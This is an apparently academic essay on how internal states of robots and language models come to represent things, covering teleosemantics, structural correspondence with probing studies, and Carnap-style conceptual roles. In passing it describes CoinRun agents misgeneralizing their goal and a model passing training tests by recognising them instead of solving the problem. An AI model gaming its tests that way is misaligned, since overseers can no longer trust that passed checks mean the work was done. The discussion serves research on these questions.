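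Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that such theories explain what a state represents in a system already organised to represent things, but not how a system first comes to be organised that way. Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only to an observer. K arguably meets this requirement during training, because a wrong grasp leads to a change in the weights. After the engineers freeze the weights, nothing in the robot registers a mistake, whereas a frog that snaps at pellets stays hungry.

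### What a language model's training favours

Unlike the robot, a language model might learn only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its states can still be about the world, because those states can carry information about the world and training can select them for doing so.

They think the first requirement is easy to meet. People who see, handle and discuss things wrote the training text, so its patterns depend partly on what those things are like. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned of it from others. A language model is connected to things through other people in the same way.

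Williams doubts that this is enough, because people often use a word when the thing it refers to is absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But this objection is stronger for particular objects than for general facts, because a large body of text can carry a lot of information about what coconuts are like even if the writers were nowhere near one.

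The second requirement is harder to meet, because pre-training only rewards predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from further functions that the model might serve by predicting text. Their clearest example is feedback training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts will tend to survive this process because they help produce accurate answers, and so they acquire the function of tracking those facts. If the model later makes something up, one of these states may have failed to perform that function, which is what misrepresentation requires.

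Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training could be enough in some areas. There are many more descriptions than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They expect this mainly where strict rules govern the text, as in records of board games.

Williams gives an example in which the correct prediction is a false statement. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

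We can add some numbers to show which way pre-training would push. Developers typically penalise a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 95% of new texts say Warsaw and 5% say Kraków. A model that gives those same probabilities has an average penalty of

0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A better-informed model might give Kraków 95% and Warsaw 5%. Its average penalty is

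0.95 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 2.85

Further pre-training on these texts would push the better-informed model towards the false answer. True sentences are often probable, but when they aren't, the training penalty still depends only on the text. Shea rejected "speck" as what the frog's state represents because the prey's nutrition, not its appearance, sustained the habit. By the same reasoning, a pre-trained model's states seem to have the function of tracking what people write. Board games may be an exception, because the position on the board always determines which moves a game record can legally contain.

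The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that when a language model writes that the earth is flat, it isn't misrepresenting anything by its own standard, since it may be predicting the text very well. On this view, the sentence is false only for the reader, as with a false sentence in Wikipedia.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends this to feedback training, on the grounds that developers train a model to predict text throughout its training. Any beliefs the model had would then be about statistical relations between pieces of text. This doesn't seem to follow, because natural selection favours only what helps genes to spread, yet the frog's visual state isn't about genes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also reject the argument that language models can't represent the world because nobody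 trained them to. Feedback training can also penalise a very probable sentence for being false. Judges who know about Kraków will mark "Warsaw" down however many people still write it.

### Whose world the feedback is about

But judges who haven't heard about the move will reward "Warsaw", just as the gold dealer would reward the robot for grabbing pyrite. This difficulty underlies *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper accepts the teleosemantic account for the sake of argument and concludes that language models have trouble meeting the account's requirement of a selection history. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, which trains the model further, redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

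The reasoning about the frog supports this conclusion. If the frog's state means "food" because food nourishes the frog and other specks don't, then the model's state seems to mean "what the judges believe", because the reward depends on the judges' beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' beliefs are sensitive to the facts, especially if the judges look things up. In that case the facts help explain which answers got rewarded and therefore which states survived. The challenge is strong if the judges rated answers from memory and weaker if they checked each one carefully. Even if the challenge succeeds completely, the fine-tuned model has states about something other than text, because what people believe is a fact about people. The paper argues that a system can understand things, or show similar competence, without having states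 that are directed at the world.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory is plausible for frogs because a frog goes hungry when its own internal state is wrong. Training, however, selects a language model for producing language that judges find suitable, and the model only borrows the judges' connection to the world. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

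We think the Mars example shows less than Cojocariu wants. If we moved a frog to a pond full of drifting pellets, it would snap at them, and teleosemanticists would say it was misrepresenting them as food. Bad advice on Mars could likewise be a mistake about the world, and only a state with content can be mistaken. The point about borrowing is more serious. A child also learns about uranium from other people's corrections, but Cojocariu would say that the child had contact with the world before the lessons began.

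These objections apply to feedback that depends on someone's opinion, but not all training uses such feedback. Developers can have a model write a program and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. The reward then depends on what the program does when it runs, whether or not anyone believes it works, so the conclusion that fine-tuning redirects a model towards human beliefs doesn't obviously apply. Some automatic checks do depend on human beliefs. For example, a program that compares answers with a list someone made before Poland moved its capital would still reward "Warsaw", because the list records what that person believed at the time.

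Tests can also be too narrow. A program might pass by recognising the tests and returning the expected results, without solving the general problem. If that happened often in training, the model's states could have the function of tracking what passes the tests. Automatic checks bring the feedback closer only to the part of the world that they measure.

Robots offer a more direct connection to the world. In a 2026 look back at their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that a camera or a body isn't enough to give a system's states content. A language model that only sends commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing new. But they single out recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's own bodily states and actions. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings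 as intended. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such states might be about features of the world that match no human concept.

All these arguments assume that an AI system's functions come from its training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this assumption ("etiological" here means historical) and proposes that the functions come from what people design, deploy or use the system for. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, regardless of what its training rewarded, and the function of each part is whatever it contributes to answering them. On this view, "Warsaw" is wrong after the move because people are using the model to find out the capital.

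One objection is that engineers can't give a function to a part they don't know about. The author replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals help it last by forming plates. The proposal also suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its current job.

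The drawback is that meaning again depends on users. K would stop meaning gold when the robot's new owners used it to collect pyrite, and the same chatbot state could mean different things for a novelist and a journalist. That may be fine for engineering, but it doesn't provide a meaning that belongs to the system itself.

### Coins and the ends of levels

Even when we know exactly what a system was rewarded for, that history may fit several contents. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

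Suppose some internal state guided these agents to the right. It could mean "the coin is that way", which was false in the new levels, or "the end of the level is that way", which was still true. Every reward in training came when the agent was at both the coin and the end, so a state that tracked either one would have done equally well.

A follower of Millikan or Shea has a reason to choose the coin as the meaning. The game rewarded the agents for touching the coin and would have done so wherever the coin was, so the end of the level mattered only because the coin was there. A follower of Neander would ask what the agents' visual processing had come to respond to, and their behavior in the new levels suggests that it was largely the end. The same disagreement arises over the frog, but here we can read the reward rule in the game's code.

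More varied training helps with this tie. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Armstrong and colleagues, in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), then built an agent that could reach the moved coin without any new rewards from the altered levels. The old rewards fitted both goals equally well, so the agent's success must have come from the design of the learning method.

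But touching the coin also finishes the level. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is to finish will get the same reward in every level, wherever the designers put the coin. To separate "coin" from "whatever finishes the level", the designers would have to change the rules of the game or find a difference in how the agent's internal states relate to one another.

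## Meaning as a match between internal and external structure

Structural-correspondence theorists hold that internal states represent things in the world at least partly because the relations among the states match relations among the things.

### Maps and place cells

Take an ordinary road map. Let f be the function that takes each dot on the map to a town. Let R(a, b) mean that dot a is further left than dot b, and let S(x, y) mean that town x lies further west than town y. The map corresponds to the country in this respect if

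R(a, b) holds whenever S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

A map matches the towns it shows if, whenever one town lies west of another, its dot is further left. The match is exact if a dot is further left only when its town lies further west. A match can also be partial. Five towns make ten pairs, and a map that places nine pairs in the right order matches better than one that places six.

R and S don't have to be the same kind of relation. Williams gives the example of place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region mammals use for memory and navigation. Each cell is most active when a rat is in a particular spot in a familiar area. Cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly, so they tend to be active together. In this example, f maps each cell to its spot, R is strong mutual excitation between cells, and S is adjacency between spots. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs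 this network "offline", before the rat moves, and uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

In 1991, the philosopher Chris Swoyer called this kind of use "surrogative reasoning", in which someone works out facts about one thing by working on a stand-in with the same structure. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) distinguished two kinds of resemblance. A paint sample resembles the wall by having the same colour, but a brain state can represent yellow without being yellow, as long as it is related to other brain states roughly as yellow is related to other colours.

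In a 1996 book, Cummins used structure to explain error. He distinguished what a representation represents from its target, the thing the system applies it to on a given occasion. A tourist who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Porto has an accurate map of Lisbon but is applying it to the wrong city. This account of error is attractive because the map keeps its content however badly someone uses it. But it assumes that the map's structure makes it a map of Lisbon.

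### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman explained why structure alone can't do that. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world.

Suppose the robot has three internal states, a, b and c, and the relation R holds from a to b, from b to c, and in no other case. We can pair these states with any three of the robot's stones, say numbers 7, 12 and 30, and define S as the relation that holds from stone 7 to stone 12, from stone 12 to stone 30, and in no other case. S then matches R exactly. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 = 997,002,000 ways to pick three stones in order, and we can define a matching relation for each of them. So if we are told that the robot's states match some relation among the stones, we learn only that there are at least three stones.

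The natural reply is that S is a cheat, because it's only a list of pairs. A defender could insist on real relations, such as being heavier or brighter. That helps, but someone then has to say which relations are real, and this is no longer a fact about structure. It also leaves too many candidates. The same three stones have an order by weight, an order by brightness and an order by the date someone dug them up, and a chain of three states can match all of these. (Hilary Putnam later used a similar trick against theories of reference.)

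### Exploitation

Few theorists therefore think a match alone is enough. Theorists usually also require that the system exploit the match, and Williams, drawing on Shea, splits this requirement into two tests.

One test, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing depends on the internal relation. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and with some ingenuity we could map their shades onto something outside the head. The shades still don't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

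The other test, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its tasks when the match is closer. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the brain might even use the distances between its patterns. But the match would fail this test, because the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved.

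We can apply the two tests together to the robot. Suppose its camera gives four stones values from 1 to 4 on an internal scale, with 4 going to the stone that reflects the most light. The brighter stones also happen to be heavier, so the scale matches both brightness and weight. If nothing in the robot uses the scale, the scale fails the first test and represents neither. Now suppose the gripper squeezes harder for higher values, and the robot lifts all four stones safely. If someone then paints the heaviest stone black, its value drops to the bottom of the scale, the gripper squeezes too gently, and the stone falls.

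After the painting, the scale still matches brightness perfectly but no longer matches weight, which is why the robot failed. So on this account the scale represents weight, although light triggers every value on it. Triggers and correspondence give different answers here, and correspondence seems better, at least for explaining why the robot drops things. Millikan would probably agree, since the gripper needed the scale to match weight.

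Gładziejewski argues in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* that guiding action is not enough to make a state a representation, though some philosophers hold that it is. In the paper's example, three people cross an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls, and another reads a map. All three have a guide, but according to Gładziejewski only the map reader is directly using a representation. The map counts as one because its success as a guide depends on how closely its structure matches the city's.

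The trail is a harder case than this suggests, because the balls come in the same order as the places on the route, and moving one would send the walker the wrong way. But nobody can consult the trail from a distance, for example to plan a different route at home, whereas the rat seems to use its place cells in this way.

Gładziejewski also borrows an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and it is useful because it does, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Gładziejewski concludes that the cells that make a frog snap are likewise links in a causal chain and don't represent flies. By that standard, if K only closes the gripper, it isn't a representation, and there is no point in asking whether it means gold or yellow light.

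Gładziejewski asks whether calling a state a representation explains anything that the causal account leaves out. It does for the map, since a misprint on it explains a wrong turn, but it's less clear whether it does for K. Teleosemanticists will object that they can already say when K is wrong, but that is a different question.

Some systems also act well without any such structure inside them. In 2003 Randall Beer analysed a simulated creature that artificial evolution had shaped to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It could tell them apart, yet it had no internal state that reliably correlated with either shape. Good performance is therefore not enough evidence of an internal match, so researchers have to examine the system's internal states.

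### Colours, places and capital cities

The best-known searches for such matches in language models date from 2021 to 2023, and the models were weak by current standards.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether 18 English colour words produce similar activations in language models when the colours they name look similar to people. They placed the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. They then put each word into 366 template sentences, averaged the resulting activations, and compared the similarities between words with the distances between colours. At BERT's best layer, the rank correlation was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that BERT's activations and CIELAB give the same ranking of which of two pairs of colours is more alike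 roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That is a real match, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, but the advantage over word statistics looks small. A much simpler method, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, scored 0.23. Counts of neighbouring words, corrected for how common each word is, reached 0.17. Abdou and colleagues concluded that large-scale training captures colour "markedly better" than simple models do, but in their other test, which predicted colours from the vectors, BERT scored 0.76 and fastText 0.72. Another model reached 0.33 on the rank correlation when it was given the words without sentences, but the average across layers in that condition was close to zero.

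Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, worked on a much larger scale. They fed the names of 39,585 places around the world to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations, and tested it on names it hadn't seen. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and for the dates of deaths, artworks and news headlines. They trained the probes but not the models.

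They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for American places, 0.84 for the years historical figures died, and only 0.36 for places in New York.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the model might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn where each country is from the correct answers in its training data, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called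 this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the layout.

None of this is evidence about whether the model uses the layout. There was, however, a small causal test for time. A 7-billion-parameter model was given prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19", and forcing a single neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted.

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looks more directly at a relation, the one between a country and its capital. When a model is asked for the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a vector to the activations that changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector when the model was about to name another country, and "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the right capital rose in the model's ranking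 without becoming its answer, and in 37% of cases the vector had no effect.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar example, which also shows that the effect can be rough. The model GPT-J recommended Florence to travellers to Italy. After the researchers added a country-to-capital vector, it recommended Rome, but then wrongly described Rome as the largest city in the world.

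These results partly satisfy the test of causal sensitivity. For success relevance, Williams cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little.

### Whether word statistics explain the match

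A rival explanation for all of these findings is that the model uses a match between its internal states and the statistics of language, which themselves match the world. Suppose f maps each internal state a to a pattern of word use, g maps patterns of word use to places, and both preserve relations. Then the combined function, g(f(a)), also preserves relations, so the internal states match the world even if the model only ever uses their match with language.

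Plain word vectors had already suggested that internal structure can match external structure. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) found that subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding "Italy" gives a result close to "Rome". Vectors learned only from which words appear near each other therefore contained an offset between countries and their capitals.

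In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same check on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He replaced the model's activations with fixed word vectors and fitted the same kind of probe. For one set, GloVe, he averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, had a separate vector for each person or place with a Wikipedia article. The results below are for the names that all the methods covered.

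| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

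The entity vectors come close to the language models on R², but they have the advantage that someone has already identified which place each name refers to, such as which Paris. Part of the signal comes from unexpected word associations. Vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while vectors for western ones are closer to those for the names of American universities.

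A high R² is also weak evidence of a map. A lookup table that assigned each place the average position of places in its country would score 0.96, higher than Llama-2. Within a country, Llama-2's predictions put places in only roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average.

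Still, the language models do better in the table than his emphasis on R² suggests. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R² for places, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. The continent test is also very demanding, because a probe trained without the Americas cannot learn how the model's own coordinates continue there.

Even spelling gives away a lot. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates of world places from short runs of letters in their names and reached an R² of 0.61. This suggests judging a probe by how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score it covers. For the largest Llama-2 model that is

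(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77

So the model's activations contain much information that spelling doesn't. For New York, however, spelling alone scored 0.33, close to the best probe's 0.36. Garg concludes that the New York probe results can't show whether the probes are reading a map of the city or just borough names and numbers in the place names.

Barenholtz and Garg show how much the statistics contain. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why they contain it. Their simplest case is the months, which language models tend to arrange in a circle. Simple word-vector methods choose vectors so that the dot product of two words reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. (The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.) How often two months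 occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If a method places the months at steps of 30° around a circle, the dot product of the months at angles x and y is

cos x · cos y + sin x · sin y = cos(x − y)

This value depends only on how far apart the two months are. It is about 0.87 for December and January and −1 for December and June. A circle therefore stores the counts well, and nobody has to specify that the year is a cycle. The actual counts also produce smaller ripples on top of the circle, which Karkada and colleagues predict. Similar reasoning gives a curved line for historical years and a rough map for American states. Karkada and colleagues did not explain hierarchies of concepts, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces those to the same source.

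In their most revealing experiment, they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words preserved this arrangement, because "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words did not help.

This supports the rival explanation but also makes it look less like a debunking. "Ski" goes with December because people in the north ski in winter. The statistics have a circular structure because the year does, and the model gets that structure from the year through the text. Causal theories faced the same difficulty with the chain from gold to light to K, where gold and light were both candidates for K's content. Here too, finding that the statistics are an intermediate link doesn't settle whether the state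 represents them or the year.

Some evidence suggests that simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain how language models connect words to things. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned from child-directed speech, with separate symbols for words and for things in the surroundings. Early in training, how often a word and its thing appeared together predicted how much the thing helped the model to predict the word. Later the models kept improving in ways that co-occurrence counts didn't predict. This doesn't show that the models' internal structure matches the world's, since the later gains might depend on subtler patterns in the same data.

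More recent studies add causal evidence. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that pushing activations along directions that encode relations changed the probability of the correct word, raising or lowering it, most strongly in the middle layers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that altering a model's spatial states shifted its answers accordingly, but described those states as "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making". These results are good reasons to think that some models are sensitive to their internal structure, but like Chen's experiment, they don't establish which external structure makes that sensitivity useful.

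Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a layer's geometry to fit the facts more closely, then adjusting it to fit the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This only works where the facts and the word statistics imply different geometries. Capital cities are a promising case, because "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

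A model that has only learned to predict text performs better when it gives more probability to what people write. It might still use the facts to do this, for instance by working out the true capital and then allowing for how often people get it wrong. If moving Australia's vectors towards the Canberra pattern improved even that model's predictions, the match with the world would explain part of its performance. None of the studies described here has made the comparison, so it remains open which of the two matches the models use for capitals, colours and maps.

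## Meaning as a place in a growing network of relations

Children usually learn that gold is a yellow metal, and some people later learn that it is very dense and that nitric acid doesn't dissolve it. On a conceptual-role theory, these links to other concepts are part of what the word "gold" means to the people who have learned them. K's links to other predicates could likewise be part of its meaning. By itself, K is only on or off, so it could correspond to any division of the stones into two groups. Each link between K and another predicate rules out some of those divisions.

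### Carnap's reduction sentences

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap asked how scientists can introduce a new predicate using only predicates that already have a meaning. He showed that the obvious method, defining it, can fail. Suppose we define a thing as soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. A wooden match that burnt up without ever touching water would then wrongly count as soluble, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

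Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence: if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves. This leaves the match undecided. In general, for a test T and a response R, the sentence has the form

T(x) → (K(x) ↔ R(x))

A thing given the test is K if it responds and not K if it doesn't. The sentence implies nothing about things that are never given the test.

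We could turn this into a full definition by deciding that all untested things are K, or that none of them are. Carnap thought scientists prefer to leave such cases open until they learn more. They would have to withdraw a definition when they found a new test, but they can keep a reduction sentence and add others.

Suppose K starts out with no link to the camera or to anything else, and the robot learns to weigh stones in air and under water. A lump of gold that weighs 193 grams in air seems to weigh 183 grams under water. The missing 10 grams is the weight of the water the lump pushes aside, so its volume is 10 cubic centimetres and its density is 193/10 = 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. Pyrite's density is only about 5. The robot adopts this sentence:

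- If the robot weighs x both ways, then x is K if and only if x has a density above 15.

The robot then learns an acid test. It rubs a stone on a dark slab and puts nitric acid on the streak. Gold leaves a yellow streak that survives the acid, while pyrite leaves a greenish-black one. The robot tries this on 200 stones it has already weighed, and finds that a yellow streak survives for every K stone and for no others. So it adopts a second sentence:

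- If the robot does the acid test on x, then x is K if and only if a yellow streak remains.

It can now apply K to stones it has never weighed. Carnap thought that scientists discover such laws in cases where the predicate already has a meaning, and then decide to keep them true in cases where it had none.

He also considered the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. This law isn't a test, but it implies that the burnt match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood are. The robot might similarly learn that pieces of one stone are either all K or all not K. The table shows how K could spread through the 1,000 stones.

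| What the robot has learned | K settled | K undefined |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 1,000 |
| density test, done on 400 stones | 400 | 600 |
| acid test, done on 200 of those and 300 others | 700 | 300 |
| pieces of one stone go together, which covers 100 untested stones | 800 | 200 |

The table shows how much meaning K has at each stage of the robot's learning. K can therefore be undefined for 200 stones, even though each of them surely is or isn't gold throughout.

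A single reduction sentence of this kind makes no claim about the world. If K had no meaning before, the robot can't be wrong to use it for dense stones. Together, however, the two sentences do make a claim. If a stone has had both tests, it is K if and only if it is dense, and K if and only if its yellow streak survives. It follows that

a stone that has had both tests is dense if and only if its yellow streak survives.

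The resulting claim about stones doesn't mention K, and it could be false. Carnap's own example is electric current, which scientists can measure by the heat it produces in a wire, the movement it causes in a magnetic needle, or the silver it deposits from a solution. Together, the reduction sentences for these methods imply that the methods will agree.

This partly answers Fodor's complaint that, under procedural semantics, adding an acid test would give K a new meaning. If the density test fixed only part of K's meaning, the acid test can add to that meaning without overturning the earlier results.

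### When the tests disagree

The robot's claim holds for its 1,000 stones, but a nugget of platinum would refute it. Platinum has a density of about 21.5, so the nugget is K by the first sentence, but it leaves no yellow streak, so it isn't K by the second. To resolve the contradiction, the robot could require a density between 19 and 20, or let K cover platinum and give up the acid test.

Calling one sentence the meaning of K and the other a discovery doesn't settle which one the robot should give up, because the roles would be reversed if the robot had learned the acid test first. *Theoretical Terms and Partial Definitions (1965)* discusses this difficulty of separating partial definitions from empirical claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science*, all formal accounts of theoretical terms deny that we can sort a theory's axioms into those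 that are true by meaning and those that are true because of the facts.

Faulty equipment is also a problem, because if the scale jams, the density sentence implies that a lump of gold isn't K. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics in the 1960s attacked rules linking theories to observations on roughly these grounds, saying that the rules mixed up questions of meaning with experimental design, measurement and causation. A robot with only one test can't discover that its scale has jammed, but a second test would at least give it a contradiction.

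Now we reconnect the camera and add a third sentence, that a stone in front of the camera is K if and only if it reflects yellow light. This conflicts with the density test on the 20 stones that counted as errors if K meant gold. If the robot gives up the camera sentence and treats yellow light as a fallible sign of K, those stones still count as the camera's mistakes, but they don't if it gives up the other two sentences.

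The density and acid tests both disagree with the camera. A good reason to trust them over the camera is that they would probably agree with further tests that work in quite different ways, such as melting the stones. Counting the tests on each side isn't a good method, because we could make the numbers equal by fitting a second camera. On this approach, a mistake is a classification that doesn't fit the rest of the network. Only once the robot has a network does it have this standard of error, which doesn't depend on an engineer's intentions or a history of rewards.

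### Symbols for things inside and outside the machine

Carnap assumed that some predicates, such as "yellow" or "dissolves", already have a meaning. For a machine, we also have to explain where those meanings come from. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, a paper for the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman started with symbols for things inside the machine.

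Suppose an instruction contains the number 2048, which makes the processor fetch whatever is in memory location 2048. Sloman holds that 2048 refers to that location for the machine, because the symbol makes the machine's activity involve that location. In the same way, an instruction means the action it makes the machine perform. A symbol refers to a number if the machine uses the symbol as people use numbers, to count and add.

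Fodor objected that a program's symbols are about memory locations if they are about anything. Sloman accepts much of this and treats it as the foundation for more sophisticated kinds of meaning. His account is causal, but the causation runs in the opposite direction from the theories discussed earlier, because the symbol makes the machine go to the memory location rather than the location activating the symbol.

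Even inside the machine, some meanings need more than this. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". But if 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same circuit computes "or", because it outputs "false" only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading. Sloman suggests several things that could decide between them, such as a mechanism that checks stored sentences and rejects some of them. "True" would then be the label for sentences that tend to survive checking. A deeper difference would come from goals, since true beliefs generally help a machine make plans that work.

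Symbols for things outside the machine are harder to explain, because the machine may have no direct access to those things. Sloman's main idea is implicit definition, in which a set of axioms partly defines terms by limiting what they could stand for. The axioms of geometry do this for "point" and "line". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), Newton's laws of motion and laws about particular forces, such as gravity, together determine the meaning of "force".

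Sloman thinks that someone blind from birth can give colour words much the same meanings as a sighted person, because so much of the meaning lies in links to words both understand, such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe". A robot's data structures can also serve as axioms. If the robot uses them to guide its movements and predict the results, its predictions will be correct only in some environments.

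Sloman compares two programs. One controls cameras and mechanical arms, and also has a screen and keyboard. The other has only a screen and keyboard, and lacks the parts of the first program that deal with cameras and arms. He argues that the second program can still think about the same world, much as palaeontologists can think about animals that nobody has ever seen. The second program resembles a language model trained only on text.

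But he doesn't think structure is enough by itself. A program without any causal link to our world could think only that there is some world of a certain kind. To think about the Tower of London, or about magnetism as it exists here, it needs some link to them, though the link can run through other people. Such links reduce the ambiguity of the program's symbols but never remove all of it.

### Tethering

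In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued that symbols must get their meaning "from the ground up", starting with the senses. In *Getting meaning off the ground* (2002), Sloman rejected this as a new version of an old mistake, the doctrine that all simple concepts come from experience of examples. Following Kant, he pointed out that experiencing a triangle already requires some grasp of space. He also cited deer, which can see and run with the herd soon after birth, as evidence that evolution supplies some concepts ready-made.

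His alternative is that a system of symbols gets a rough meaning from its own structure, and that "tethers", his term for links to the senses, then narrow that meaning.

We can see how tethering works by giving the robot a very small theory. It has two predicates, K and J, and a relation R, and it accepts three sentences:

- Nothing is both K and J.
- All K things and all J things are yellow.
- Every K thing bears R to every J thing.

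If "yellow" already has its usual meaning, the sentences are true when K means gold, J means pyrite and R means "is denser than". They are also true when K means pyrite, J means gold and R means "is less dense than". Nothing in the theory favours either reading. If R is now connected to the scale, so that the robot applies it when the first of two equal-sized stones weighs more, the second reading is ruled out. This narrows what K and J can mean as well as R, although neither K nor J has its own sensor.

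Even with the tether, K could mean brass, which is yellow and denser than pyrite. If the robot learns that K things have a density of about 19.3, that rules out brass too. Sloman mentions both ways of narrowing a meaning, by attaching symbols to the world and by adding new axioms. His own example of ambiguity comes from projective geometry, where any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. If we swap "point" and "line" throughout, the axioms stay true.

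This approach explains how a symbol with no trigger can have a meaning. It also avoids having to find a sensor for every predicate, which would be hopeless for "electron" or "next year". But it leaves open what a tether has to be. The link between R and the scale is causal, so the problem of distance comes back. R might be about density, or only about readings on the scale. More structure helps here because it can separate the two. For instance, if the robot learns that scales can jam, it has to treat the reading and the density as different things.

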